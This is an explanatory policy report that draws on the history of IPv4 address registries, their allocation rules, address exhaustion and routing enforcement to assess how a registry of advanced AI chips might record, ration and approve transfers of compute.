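# Designing registries for scarce AI compute: lessons from internet address allocation

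## What are the internet number registries, and what is AI compute?

An internet number registry gives out internet addresses and keeps the public list of who holds them. There are five regional registries, all non-profit, each serving a different part of the world. The oldest opened in 1992, and the five have since managed the supply of unassigned addresses as it went from plentiful to almost gone.

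AI compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. It comes from specialised processors called AI chips. A few companies design these chips, even fewer can manufacture them, and for years buyers have wanted more than the factories could make. Some policy researchers want a registry that would list who holds each advanced chip. The address registries are an obvious source of experience, because their staff have already had to record, ration and approve the resale of a scarce resource worldwide.

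### Addresses and blocks

A device on the internet sends data in packets, and each packet carries the address of its destination. In version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), which went into service on 1 January 1983, an address is a 32-bit number, usually written as four smaller numbers separated by dots, such as 192.0.2.53. Thirty-two bits allow 2³², or 4,294,967,296, different values. A later version, IPv6, has much longer addresses, but IPv4 is still more common, according to *Number Resources*, a guide from IANA, the body that coordinates addresses worldwide.

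Each public address must belong to only one network. Routers, the machines that pass packets between networks, choose a path by looking at the destination address. If a bank in Oslo and a university in Lima used the same address, some packets for the bank would end up in Lima, and neither could rely on receiving its own traffic. *The Internet Numbers Registry System* (Housley, Curran and colleagues, 2013), the standard description of how the registries work, therefore treats an accurate list, with no number given to two parties, as a core requirement.

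Routers cannot store a separate path for each of four billion addresses, so networks receive them in consecutive runs, or blocks. The number after the slash in a block's name is the number of leading bits that all its addresses share. A /24 fixes 24 of the 32 bits and leaves eight free, which gives 2⁸ or 256 addresses. For example, 192.0.2.0/24 runs from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255. A /n holds 2³²⁻ⁿ addresses, so reducing n by one doubles the size of the block. A /22 holds 1,024 addresses, a /16 holds 65,536 and a /8 holds 16,777,216.

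The IPv4 address space consists of 256 /8 blocks. About 35 blocks' worth of addresses serve special purposes, such as private networks, according to the *IPv4 Address Report* (2026). That leaves about 221 blocks, or 3.7 billion addresses, for the public internet.

### From Jon Postel's list to five registries

At first, Jon Postel, a computer scientist who helped design the internet's basic protocols, kept the list of assigned numbers alone as a volunteer, by legend in a paper notebook. The story comes from a history of the system by Karrenberg, Ross and two colleagues, all registry employees. The list existed only to stop two networks from using the same number. Anyone who wanted addresses wrote to Postel, and from time to time he published the current assignments.

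Nobody at that stage worried much about waste. Blocks came in three sizes, now written as /8, /16 and /24. A campus with 600 machines was too big for a /24, so it could take a /16 and leave more than 60,000 addresses idle. Richter, Allman and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Primer on IPv4 Scarcity* that 43 organisations or networks had registered blocks of the largest size by 1981. Those blocks held more than 700 million addresses, far more than the number of machines then online.

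By 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year, and according to one forecast that August, /16 blocks would run out in 1994. Engineers responded by abolishing the three fixed block sizes in 1993, so that a network could receive a block close to the size it needed. They also split up the administration of addresses, which had moved from Postel's list to contractors of the US government, because a single office could not keep up with requests, had no settled source of international funding and was far from most of the people it served.

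European network operators set up the first regional registry, RIPE NCC in Amsterdam, which was fully working by May 1992. APNIC, for Asia and the Pacific, began in 1993 as a pilot project in Tokyo and later moved to Brisbane. ARIN took over the American work in December 1997 as an independent non-profit corporation. IANA's *Number-related Documents* date the recognition of LACNIC, for Latin America and the Caribbean, to 7 November 2002, and that of AFRINIC, for Africa, to 8 April 2005. Postel died in October 1998, before the last two existed. His colleague Vint Cerf titled the memorial he wrote that month *I REMEMBER IANA* (1998), after the function Postel had performed almost single-handedly.

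IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is at the top of the chain that distributes internet addresses. Housley and colleagues describe it as a role, not an organisation. Public Technical Identifiers has carried out that role since 2016, according to RIPE NCC's *IANA*. It is owned by ICANN, the non-profit corporation that also coordinates domain names. While stocks lasted, IANA gave addresses to a regional registry in /8 blocks whenever the region's free pool ran low. The regional registry gave smaller blocks to its members, mostly internet service providers, and the providers assigned addresses to households and firms. Some Asian and Latin American countries also have a national registry between the regional registry and the providers. Almost anyone may propose a change to a regional registry's rules, and a proposal passes when the people who discuss it on mailing lists and at open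 meetings reach rough agreement.

Postel and his successors gave out the early blocks, known as legacy addresses, before the regional registries existed, so these blocks never went through this process. Richter and colleagues estimated that legacy addresses made up about 37% of usable public addresses in February 2015. ARIN's region held most of them. Networks were advertising more than 90% of the addresses that the regional registries had allocated, but only about half of the legacy space. A network advertises a block by telling other networks that its addresses can be reached there. It can do this without using every address in the block, so both figures are upper limits on actual use.

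### How the addresses ran out

The five regions had agreed in advance how to divide the last of the global pool. Under a policy that ICANN ratified in 2009, IANA would give each registry one /8 when only five were left, regardless of demand. The registries' own pools ran down over the following decade.

- **3 February 2011.** IANA gave out its last five /8s at a ceremony, as ARIN reported in *The IANA IPv4 Address Free Pool is now Depleted* (2011).
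- **April 2011.** APNIC reached its final /8. ARIN's *APNIC Announces its IPv4 Address Pool Reaches Final /8* (2011) gives the date as 15 April, while the *IPv4 Address Report* has 19 April.
- **14 September 2012.** RIPE NCC reached its final /8 and from then on gave out small blocks, each a /22. It made the last of these allocations on 25 November 2019, as Pediaditis (2019) announced in *The RIPE NCC has run out of IPv4 Addresses*.
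- **10 June 2014.** LACNIC was down to a single /10, about 4.2 million addresses, according to McConachie (2014), in *LACNIC Enters Phase 2 Of Final IPv4 Address Countdown*. It reserved its last available block in August 2020, by the account in LACNIC's *IPv4 Exhaustion* (2020).
- **24 September 2015.** ARIN (2015) issued the final addresses in its free pool.
- **3 April 2017.** AFRINIC began to allocate from its last /8, with a ceiling of a /13 (524,288 addresses) on any one block. From 13 January 2020 the ceiling was a /22, according to AFRINIC (2020).

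The run-out dates mark different events. ARIN had no addresses left on its date, whereas APNIC and RIPE NCC had just opened a last reserve, which they gave out in small blocks so that new companies could still get some. APNIC still had roughly three million free addresses in August 2026, and AFRINIC about 650,000. According to APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026), the five registries together had only 3.95 million addresses available at the end of 2025, compared with 3.687 billion already allocated to networks. Organisations in the United States held 43.7% of the allocated total, or 4.67 addresses per inhabitant, while India had 0.03 per inhabitant.

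### Why holders did not simply move to IPv6

The engineers who maintain the internet's standards settled on the outline of IPv6, the replacement for IPv4, in 1994 and published a complete specification in December 1998. Its addresses are 128 bits long, which allows enough of them for every device anyone could plausibly build. Yet hardly any traffic used IPv6 when IANA's pool of IPv4 addresses emptied twelve years later.

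Part of the trouble was technical, because a machine with only an IPv6 address cannot talk directly to one with only an IPv4 address. Early adopters therefore had to run both protocols and still needed IPv4 addresses, so adopting IPv6 did little at first to relieve their own shortage. APNIC Labs (2026), the registry's research arm, concluded in a slide presentation that everyone has to run both protocols before anyone can drop IPv4. The world also cannot switch over on an agreed day.

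Companies had little incentive to move to IPv6. It worked much like IPv4 with longer addresses and was no faster or more secure, as APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) explains, so a company that paid for it got little beyond protection against a future shortage. The value of moving also depended on whether others moved. Software makers saw no point in supporting IPv6 before computers did, computer makers saw none before providers did, and providers were waiting for both. Early methods of carrying IPv6 traffic across IPv4 networks made matters worse, since one failed in 20 to 30% of connections and another in about 40%.

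Meanwhile, any network could independently stretch its IPv4 addresses with network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address. A home router gives each phone and laptop a private address, replaces it with the router's public address when a packet leaves, and uses another number in the packet, the port, to track which device should get the reply. NAT suits browsing and streaming because the user's device starts the connection. It is awkward for devices that must accept connections started by outside devices. About 30 billion devices now share some 3 billion advertised IPv4 addresses this way.

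IPv6 did spread, but slowly. The share of users who could reach an IPv6 service rose from 0.5% in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 reached half for the first time on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower worldwide figure of 42%, because APNIC weights each economy by its estimated number of internet users. It argues that the slow climb was not a failure, since companies with large IPv4 networks reasonably wanted a return on them first, while newcomers such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio had good reason to build on IPv6 from the start. The organisations with plenty of the old resource therefore had the least reason to help build the substitute. In 2024, a linear projection of APNIC's data put the end of the transition in late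 2045.

### AI chips and the route to a data centre

An AI chip is a processor that specialises in the arithmetic of AI models, chiefly multiplying very large tables of numbers, and does thousands of calculations at once. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known ones, called graphics processing units (GPUs). AMD sells a competing line, and Google and Amazon design their own. Compute is the general word for the processing power these chips supply. Buyers measure it in calculations per second or, when they rent, in chip-hours.

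Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies to manufacture them, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC prints the circuits on silicon, and for the most advanced chips it needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and a packaging plant joins the two in one module. Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn then build the modules into computers, often eight to a machine. The largest cloud companies order directly and in huge quantities, while universities and smaller firms are more likely to buy through a distributor or reseller. The servers go into a data centre, which provides the power and cooling they need, and the owner may resell them a few years later.

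Every sale along this route produces an invoice, but no one party holds them all. The chip designer knows which server maker or distributor bought a module, but after two resales it may not know who owns the finished server or which country it is running in.

Many users of AI chips rent time on them from a cloud company, by the hour or under a contract of several years, and send their work over the internet to a data centre that may be on another continent. The cloud company keeps the hardware and can cut off access, while the renter decides what to compute within the terms of the contract. A list of chip owners would therefore include the cloud company but not its customers. Internet addresses also pass through an intermediary, since a regional registry allocates them to a provider, which assigns them to households.

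The supply of IPv4 addresses is fixed, and an address that Postel assigned in 1985 works as well as one that AFRINIC assigned last month. Factories, by contrast, make more AI chips every year, and each generation outperforms the one before. A chip left in a warehouse loses value as newer ones arrive, whereas an idle address might well be worth more later.

### Recording, rationing and approving transfers

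The address registries took on three jobs at different times. The oldest is recording who holds which addresses, which was all that Postel's list did. The registries publish these records in whois, a searchable public directory. The equivalent for chips would be a ledger of who holds each advanced chip and where, with a new entry for every sale.

The regional internet registries rationed addresses by asking applicants to show that they needed them. They could do this because IANA gave them the free pool, so networks that wanted new addresses had to come to them. A chip registry would start with no such pool, because the stock of chips belongs to the designers and manufacturers, who already decide which customers to serve first. Somebody would have to give the registry control over the chip supply, or over a pool of computing time, before it could ration anything.

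Approving transfers was the last of the registries' jobs to develop. Karrenberg and colleagues list the registries' goals from a joint 1996 document: conserve addresses, keep blocks together so that routing stays manageable, and register holders. The list does not mention sales, and the conservation goal includes protecting against "market distortions" such as stockpiling. Once the free pools emptied, sales between holders became the main way to obtain IPv4 addresses, and a registry would record a new holder only if the sale met its rules. In 2025 the number of allocated addresses fell by about 0.2 million, while the registries logged transfers of more than 33 million. ARIN has had almost no addresses to ration since 2015, but it still registers holders and approves transfers every day.

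A scheme for compute could therefore adopt some of the three without the others. A government might want a ledger of chips without any control over who buys them. Or it might require permission for certain sales without keeping a full ledger, which is roughly how export licences work.

### Earlier comparisons between the internet and AI

People have looked to the internet for lessons on AI governance before. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research institute RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy parts of their governance for AI. For example, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

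Vermeer's history of the internet covers the design of its protocols, the public funding of the early networks and the privatisation of the main American research network in 1995. The Internet Engineering Task Force stands out in this history. It is an open group that writes technical standards, and it once refused a US government request to alter them to give officials lawful access to communications. Vermeer concludes that a similar model may suit AI that poses minimal risk. He looks to the nuclear model for AI that could do broad harm, requires large resources and depends on physical assets that can be monitored.

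The address registries grew out of the same community as the standards writers but faced a harder problem. Any number of people can use a standard at once, but a /16 can have only one holder, and registry staff had to refuse applicants. This makes the registries a closer comparison for allocating compute than the standards writers are. The comparison is weaker on another of Vermeer's points, that nonphysical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. An address is a number that has value because other networks accept the registry's record of who holds it, whereas a chip works whether or not anyone has recorded its owner.

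## What made networks follow the registries, and what would make chip owners follow one?

An address registry gets its authority from the companies that own the internet's cables and routers, because they check its records when they decide whose traffic to carry. The registry owns none of that equipment and has no enforcement arm of its own. An AI chip can run without such cooperation from outside companies, so a chip registry would have to get its authority from somewhere else.

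### Why networks consult the list

Suppose a hosting company in Nairobi receives a /22 block of addresses from AFRINIC. The addresses are useless until other networks know where to send packets for them, so the company asks its transit provider, a larger network that sells access to the rest of the internet, to accept its announcement of the block. Networks pass these announcements to each other through the Border Gateway Protocol, which does not itself check whether a network has any right to the addresses it announces. A careful provider therefore compares the request with the registry's record. If the block is registered to another organisation, the provider refuses, since its customer may be trying to hijack the block to receive somebody else's traffic.

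Networks all use the same list of address holders because a rival list could give the same block of addresses to two companies. Each network does best with the list its neighbours already use, so the registries keep their position without having to force anyone. Holders pay an annual fee to be on the list because networks they have no dealings with will then deliver their traffic.

APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) gives a rough idea of how closely networks follow the registries. On 11 July 2026, a router in Brisbane knew of 1,056,553 IPv4 routes, of which 478, or about one in 2,200, led to addresses that no registry had given out. This count understates the misuse because it excludes registered blocks that the wrong company announced. In *Accepting the unacceptable (reserved / unallocated space)*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, Massar (2026) complained that even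 paid transit providers still carry such routes. A provider earns money from the customer announcing them, while other networks have to deal with any spam or attacks and have no registered contact to complain to.

Another explanation is the registries' own rules. Lazanski and Murtazashvili (2026), in *Governing internet address resources*, argue that the system has lasted because it has clear boundaries, lets its community take part and monitors members credibly. Both explanations can be true. A chip registry could copy good rules and give every member a vote, but it could not recreate the need for other people's networks to recognise one's addresses.

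### What a registry can withdraw

The registry's most basic means of getting networks to comply is its contract. Under ARIN's *Registration Services Agreement* (2016), a holder gets the exclusive right to be the registrant of its addresses in ARIN's database, and accepts that the addresses are not its property. The holder must pay fees, keep its directory entry accurate and follow ARIN's policies, including later changes to them. ARIN may revoke the addresses if an invoice is still unpaid six months after it was due.

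ARIN is not allowed to revoke a holder's addresses for lack of use. By contrast, *Internet Registry IP Allocation Guidelines* (Hubbard, Kosters and colleagues, 1996) made an assignment valid only while the need for it lasted. ARIN can still refuse more addresses, or a transfer, to a holder that uses its existing ones poorly. RIPE NCC kept more of the old rule and may deregister an assignment when its purpose changes. AFRINIC's attempt to reclaim a member's addresses led to years of litigation.

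The registry can withdraw reverse lookup, which turns an address back into a name such as example.com. It provides this service by pointing to the holder's name servers. Many mail servers treat mail from an address with no name as suspicious, so losing reverse lookup can stop a company's email from arriving. The company's website would still load, because ordinary lookup, which turns a name into an address, would still work.

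Route certificates come closer to controlling the traffic itself. They belong to the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which lets routers check the registry's records automatically:

1. The registry issues a digital certificate that covers the holder's blocks.
2. The holder signs a route origin authorisation, a statement of which network may announce a block.
3. Other networks download these statements, check the signatures and compare them with the routes they receive.
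4. A route that matches is valid, and one that conflicts is invalid. If no statement covers the block, the result is "not found".

Networks that filter routes reject invalid ones and accept the rest. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, a post by the network-monitoring company Kentik, reports that invalid routes rarely spread to more than a third of the internet because many major networks reject them. It also describes how an error in a new authorisation for North Korea's four /24 blocks caused a national outage.

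Filtering is far from universal. APNIC slides (2026) put the measure of how widely networks drop invalid routes at 26.6% worldwide, 61.3% in ARIN's region and 13.2% in APNIC's own. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) traced the paths that packets took to blocks with invalid routes. The share of traces that headed towards the unauthorised network fell from 17.9% at the start of the study to 14.0% by the end.

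Deregistration, the deletion of the holder's record, comes last. RIPE NCC's *Closure of Members, Deregistration of Internet Resources and Legacy Internet Resources* sets out the procedure. A member that breaks the rules gets a warning by email, reminders after 30 and 60 days, and, after 90 days, notice that its contract is over. RIPE NCC then announces that it will deregister the addresses. A member that answers within four weeks normally gets three months to move its customers to other addresses. During that time RIPE NCC locks the records, adds a public warning and revokes the certificates. It then deletes the entries.

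If the member does not answer, RIPE NCC may also withdraw reverse lookup and ask the upstream provider to investigate a possible hijacking. A member that lied to obtain addresses can lose the three-month grace period. Members can request arbitration, and RIPE NCC must deregister a block if a Dutch court orders it to.

### The limits of these levers

None of these steps switches off a router, so a deregistered company stays online as long as its provider carries its routes and other networks accept them. The registries have only ever promised to keep a record. Hubbard and colleagues wrote in 1996 that allocation in no way guarantees routability, and ARIN's *Number Resource Policy Manual* (2025) has nearly the same disclaimer.

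Revoking a certificate also has a limited effect. The holder's authorisations lapse, but its routes usually change from valid to "not found" rather than to invalid. Networks can hardly refuse all routes in that state, because about a third of the routes in the Brisbane count (344,151) had no authorisation. To make a route invalid, the registry would have to publish a statement that no network may announce the block. APNIC publishes such statements for addresses it has not given out, but Massar found APNIC addresses among the unallocated blocks still in circulation.

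This limit is weakening as more holders sign. In February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid, about six percentage points more than a year earlier, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). China's coverage then rose from 4% to 81% in a few months, according to Kentik. If almost every block had an authorisation, networks could start refusing routes without one, and revoking a certificate would come close to disconnecting the holder. In *Regional Address Registries, Governance and Internet Freedom*, Mueller and Kuerbis (2008) warned that scarcity and routing security could together create more centralised control over internet providers. They wanted the registries to remain neutral technical coordinators, protected from interference by national governments.

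### Holders who signed nothing

Contracts do not cover all legacy addresses. When ARIN opened, its board decided to keep serving existing holders without asking them to sign an agreement or pay. ARIN still maintains their directory entries and reverse lookup on those terms, but holders must sign an agreement to use route certificates or ARIN's routing registry, a database in which networks publish their routing plans.

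The legal position of these holders has never been fully settled. In the debates that Richter and colleagues describe, legacy holders argued that policies made after they received their addresses could not bind them. ARIN said that it would not try to reclaim legacy space unilaterally. From 2007 it offered legacy holders a special contract, with a cap on fees for those who signed by the end of 2023. At least one address broker publicly advised holders not to sign. According to ARIN's *Registration Services Agreement (RSA) FAQs*, a holder may leave the current contract if a change in terms seriously harms its rights. Its legacy blocks then return to their old status, but any addresses that ARIN issued go back to ARIN.

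Most of the region's address space is now under contract. *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026), a presentation by an ARIN director, reports that 1,547 million of ARIN's 1,651 million allocated IPv4 addresses were under an agreement in April 2026. The remaining 104 million amount to a little more than six /8s. Only 790 million addresses were covered by route authorisations, so revoking certificates could affect routing for just under half of the total.

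### An AI chip works without a record

An AI chip would run just as well if a registry deleted its entry. Its owner needs electricity, cooling and software, and none of these depends on whether other people recognise the owner's title. Two companies can use identical chips without interfering with each other, so other owners have little reason to care whether the registry is accurate, and smugglers would prefer to be left off it.

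A chip registry would therefore need somebody who can withhold something the owner wants and who has a reason to check the record first. The best opportunity comes before delivery, when the chip's designer could refuse to ship until the buyer had registered. But this covers only the first sale. To learn about resales, the registry could hold the last recorded owner responsible for a chip until that owner reported the buyer, much as many countries send a car's fines to its last registered keeper. The seller would then have a reason to report the sale, though a seller who set up a company just to buy and resell chips might close it instead.

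Export licences add the force of law. A government can refuse a licence, so a company that wants next year's chips has to stay in good standing. Licences are weaker once the chips have crossed the border. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical mechanisms, points out that export controls depend on someone being able to verify the end user, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities.

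Manufacturers could also limit warranty repairs and software updates to registered chips. This resembles the withdrawal of reverse lookup, since the owner keeps the resource but loses a useful service. Losing support would matter most to a company that runs thousands of chips and expects some to fail, and less to someone with a few servers, who could buy spare parts elsewhere and copy the software from another customer. An honest buyer of second-hand chips might also lose support because of a previous owner's missing paperwork.

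A stricter version would build the dependence into the hardware, so that a chip stopped working unless it periodically received a new licence. Its owner would need the registry at least as much as an address holder does. Ansari says that on-chip metering, which such a scheme would probably need, requires research and development. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and four more years to deploy it widely. The scheme would not cover most chips already in use.

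Data centres are the closest equivalent to transit providers. An operator could demand a registry record before it installed a customer's servers, just as a transit provider checks an address block before it accepts a route. Cloud companies already log chip type, chip-hours and power use for billing, and Ansari rates this source as deployable now. However, each company sees only its own customers, who can split their work among several cloud companies. A firm that runs chips in its own building does not appear in these logs.

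A data centre also has less reason than a transit provider to enforce a registry. A network that carries a hijacked address block causes trouble for its neighbours, who may complain or filter its routes. Unregistered chips in a rack harm none of the operator's other customers, so the operator would need an outside incentive, such as a legal penalty or a condition in its insurance.

Inspectors could count chips on site and look for signs of undeclared ones from a distance. Large clusters draw a lot of power and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect. But Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms. Modest clusters would also be easy to miss. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 150 kilowatts, which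 is a small load for a data centre. Location verification, the aim of the US Chip Security Act, could help inspectors decide where to look, but they would still need permission to enter.

A registry might also attract some owners by making their chips easier to sell or borrow against. Lenders would want to know that nobody else has a claim to chips offered as collateral, and buyers of used servers would want proof that they are not stolen. If enough lenders and buyers refused chips without a record, owners would register for their own benefit. This incentive is the closest parallel to the way networks rely on one another, but it would not affect owners who planned to keep their chips and never borrow against them.

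### Addresses and chips compared

| | IPv4 address | AI chip | Consequence for a registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Two networks using the same address lose traffic | Identical chips do not interfere with each other | Chip owners gain less from an accurate list |
| Supply | Fixed, about 3.7 billion public addresses | Grows every year | Entries never stop arriving, and a shortage can end |
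| Physical form | A number | A module inside a server | Deleting a record does not disable the chip |
| Lifespan | As long as networks use IPv4 | A few years of competitive use, often more of working life | Old entries matter less each year |
| Interchangeability | Blocks of equal size are close substitutes, though some have a bad reputation from spam | Models differ in speed, memory and software | A count of chips does not measure compute |
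| Rivalry between states | Rival states share one system of records | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China | Governments may refuse to share a list |

The obstacle in the last row may be the hardest to overcome. China's national address registry published its new route authorisations in the same worldwide system that American networks use, and Chinese networks gained protection against hijacking as a result. A similar list of chips would show a rival how much computing power the country had and where it was. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so a Chinese owner of restricted chips would have another reason to stay off any list that American officials could read.

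### What it costs to leave them idle

Hoarding chips also costs more than hoarding addresses. If an owner writes off a $30,000 chip in equal parts over five years, its book value falls by $6,000 a year. An owner who leaves 1,000 such chips idle for a year loses $6 million in book value, plus the cost of storage and interest, and gets no computing in return.

A chip ages over a year whether it is idle or in constant use, but only the owner of the busy chip gets a year of work in return. The holder of an idle address paid only registry fees and gave up the rent it might have earned, but in the years when address prices rose the address itself lost no value, so waiting was often profitable.

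A chip shortage would weaken the contrast, because resale prices need not match the values in the owner's accounts. Suppose the year-old chip would normally sell for $24,000, but a shortage raises its price by $6,000, back to the $30,000 it cost. Before storage and interest, the owner has lost nothing by leaving it in its box, and at $33,000 would have made $3,000. Prices could rise this much if factories could not expand for a year or more, or if the next generation of chips arrived late. Export rules could have the same effect by keeping older chips valuable to buyers who cannot get newer ones.

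Some companies might also hold spare chips as insurance. If a replacement takes a year to arrive, running short could delay a product and cost far more than $6,000 a chip. Hoarding could then make sense even while resale prices fell. A registry that recorded only ownership would not show which chips were idle.

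## How did allocation by demonstrated need work?

An organisation that wanted addresses had to show a registry how many machines it had, how many more it expected to connect, and how it planned to arrange them. The registry then chose a block to fit those numbers. Registries charged for their services but not for the addresses. Edelman (2009) noted in *Running Out of Numbers* that even the largest American networks paid ARIN only $18,000 a year. At that price, little except the paperwork discouraged a network from taking far more than it could use.

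Hubbard and colleagues set out the common rules in November 1996. The need test served conservation, one of the registries' three goals, which meant distributing addresses fairly according to operational need so that the supply would last as long as possible. Conservation often conflicted with the goal of keeping the number of separate routes manageable. Giving every small company a small block would save addresses, but each block might then need its own entry in routers around the world. The steering group of the Internet Engineering Task Force approved the guidelines as an accurate description of what registries did, but expressly declined to endorse the policy.

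### What an applicant had to submit

Most companies had to apply to their internet provider, which followed the same guidelines. A company could go straight to the registry if it had connections to more than one provider and favoured none of them, if it needed a /18 (16,384 addresses) or more, or if it needed unique addresses for a network that would never join the internet. Registries turned away organisations with fewer than 128 machines.

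The main document was a network plan. It listed every subnet (a section of the network with its own range of addresses), the size of its range, and the number of machines the applicant expected there over at least the next year. The applicant also described how the subnets connected and how traffic would pass between them.

The applicant then had to account for the addresses it already held, including those of every division and subsidiary under the same parent company. A group that answered honestly could not collect a new block of addresses through each subsidiary. The registry could also ask for a deployment schedule, with the number of machines going into service in each period, and for proof that the organisation existed, such as incorporation documents. Edelman says applicants often sent equipment receipts, customer lists and business plans.

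Registries could check a request in any way they thought appropriate, and could take back addresses obtained with false information. A dissatisfied applicant could appeal to the registry one level up, and ultimately to IANA. It is unclear how often any of this happened. BTW Media, an outlet that often criticises the registries, points out that public records cover successful applications but not refusals, delays or appeals, so outsiders can't measure how hard the test was to pass.

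### The 25% and 50% thresholds

Registries measured utilisation by dividing the number of connected machines by the number the block could hold. An organisation had to use 25% of a new block at once and 50% within a year. Take a company with connections to two providers, 1,100 machines now and 2,400 expected in a year:

| Block | Addresses | In use now | In use after a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
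| /21 | 2,048 | 54% | 117% | Too small |
| /20 | 4,096 | 27% | 59% | Passes |
| /19 | 8,192 | 13% | 29% | Fails both thresholds |

If the company raised its forecast to 4,200 machines to get the /19, it would pass the one-year threshold with 51%, but it would still be using only 13% of the block at the start. To qualify for the block, it would need 2,048 machines in service at the start, whatever its forecast.

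In general, an applicant with *h* machines now and *f* machines expected in a year could receive a block of at most 4*h* or 2*f* addresses, whichever was smaller. If *f* was more than twice *h*, the current count set the limit and a higher forecast did not raise it. A start-up with 150 machines and a credible plan for 5,000 could justify at most 600 addresses, which in practice meant a /23 block of 512, and it would have to apply again as it grew. These limits were guidelines, and a registry could make exceptions for an unusual network layout.

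Internet providers needed addresses for customers they had not yet signed up, so they went through a separate procedure called slow start. A new provider received a minimal block for its immediate needs. To get more, it had to show that it had assigned most of the first block to customers, and the registry then aimed to give it enough for three months. The provider's own projections of its customer base had little influence. Registries also discouraged providers from reserving a permanent address for every dial-up customer, since only some were online at any moment.

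### Looser for newcomers, stricter for repeat applicants

Under 1993 guidelines described by BTW Media, registries sized blocks by forecast need over the next 24 months, and an organisation that wanted a /16 had to plan for more than 4,096 machines on more than 32 subnets. In 1996, Hubbard and colleagues shortened the forecast to one year and added the check on present use.

ARIN later went back to 24 months. Its 2025 manual requires an end user to use 50% of the addresses within that time and has no threshold for immediate use. The company in the example could justify a /19 by persuading ARIN that it would keep growing at the same percentage rate, which would give it about 5,200 machines after two years. A newcomer qualifies for a /24 without any forecast. ARIN is stricter with repeat applicants, who must be using at least 80% of their existing addresses overall and at least 50% of each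 block. Because the free pool is empty, these rules now apply mainly to organizations buying addresses and those on a waiting list for returned ones.

RIPE NCC went further and dropped its need requirements in February 2014. According to Richter and colleagues, supporters of the change argued that members had their own reasons not to waste a scarce resource.

### How long the supply lasted

Without conservation, the supply might have run out much sooner. According to a 1990 forecast, IPv4 addresses would run out in the late 1990s. Allocation slowed sharply once the registries took over, and at the pace of the late 1990s and early 2000s the addresses would have lasted beyond 2020. In 2003 Geoff Huston of APNIC expected the supply to last another three decades (Mueller, 2008). IANA gave out its last blocks in 2011.

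The need test deserves only part of the credit for the slowdown, since flexible block sizes and private addresses also reduced demand.

The test also could not hold back genuine growth. Registries compared each applicant with a threshold, not with other applicants, so the pool of addresses shrank faster whenever more networks qualified. Networks in the Asia-Pacific region received more than half of all addresses that registries gave out in 2010 and 2011. Richter and colleagues thought this might partly reflect hoarding but might equally reflect the rapid spread of the internet in Asia.

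### How much of the space was in use

The best evidence for the need test is that networks advertised nearly all the space the registries allocated but only about half of the legacy space. The contrast probably overstates the test's effect, because legacy holders were also limited to three fixed block sizes.

Much of the advertised space was idle too. In the estimates that Richter and colleagues collected, only 47% to 60% of advertised /24s had any real activity. *Beyond Counting* (2016) found that about half of the active space in ARIN's region, where most legacy addresses are, had low utilisation and carried little traffic. Networks in the other regions, especially Latin America and Africa, used a larger share of their active space heavily.

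The share of allocated addresses that no network advertised fell from a peak of 38% in early 2003 to 16% at the end of 2025, according to APNIC. But two large holders caused the abrupt drops of recent years. Networks began advertising seven /8s of US Defense Department space in 2021, and Amazon advertised about 81 million more addresses in December 2024. Otherwise the share has been rising since 2018. The registries' rules therefore explain little of the recent improvement.

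### Who received the addresses

Richter and colleagues compiled figures for February 2015 that can be used to separate early grants from later ones. The table counts addresses in /8 blocks.

| Region | Total handed out | Legacy | Handed out later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIN | 100.5 | 64.9 | 35.6 |
| APNIC | 51.0 | 4.4 | 46.6 |
| RIPE NCC | 47.6 | 11.9 | 35.7 |
| LACNIC | 10.9 | 0.6 | 10.3 |
| AFRINIC | 4.5 | 0.02 | 4.5 |

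ARIN's region held 47% of all addresses but received only 27% of those in the last column, while the Asia-Pacific region received 35%. The early grants therefore explain more of the inequality in the totals than the need test does. The split is approximate because Richter and colleagues counted everything that ARIN's predecessors issued before December 1997 as legacy, although some of those applicants had already had to justify their requests.

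The need test did not produce equal shares per head, because registries measured need in machines and richer countries had more of them. *Lost in Space* (2014) found that the number of /24s in use in each country had a correlation of 0.96 with GDP and 0.52 with population. Africa had 16% of the world's people and 1.8% of the /24s in use, while Asia had 59% of the people and 32% of the /24s. At the end of 2025 there were 0.45 allocated addresses for each person in the world. Britain had 2.07 per head, Brazil 0.36 and China 0.24.

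The differences within Africa are larger still. Roberts (2025), in *The IPv4 Country Allocation Poverty line in Africa*, a message to AFRINIC's policy mailing list, found that allocations per head varied by a factor of nearly 60,000 between the best-served and worst-served countries. Company registrations distort such comparisons. APNIC's table lists 68.5 addresses per inhabitant for Seychelles, but it counts addresses by where the holder is based, and the holder may use them elsewhere.

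Organisations also faced very different rules depending on when they had joined. *Dimensioning the Elephant*, a 2012 Internet Governance Project study by Mueller and two colleagues, reports that universities, the US military and large companies had received huge early blocks simply by asking. A new provider in Kenya had to document its network subnet by subnet. *Lost in Space* attributes about 190,000 advertised but unused /24s to a single US Defense Department network. Those blocks contain nearly 49 million addresses, about two-thirds of what AFRINIC's region had received by 2015.

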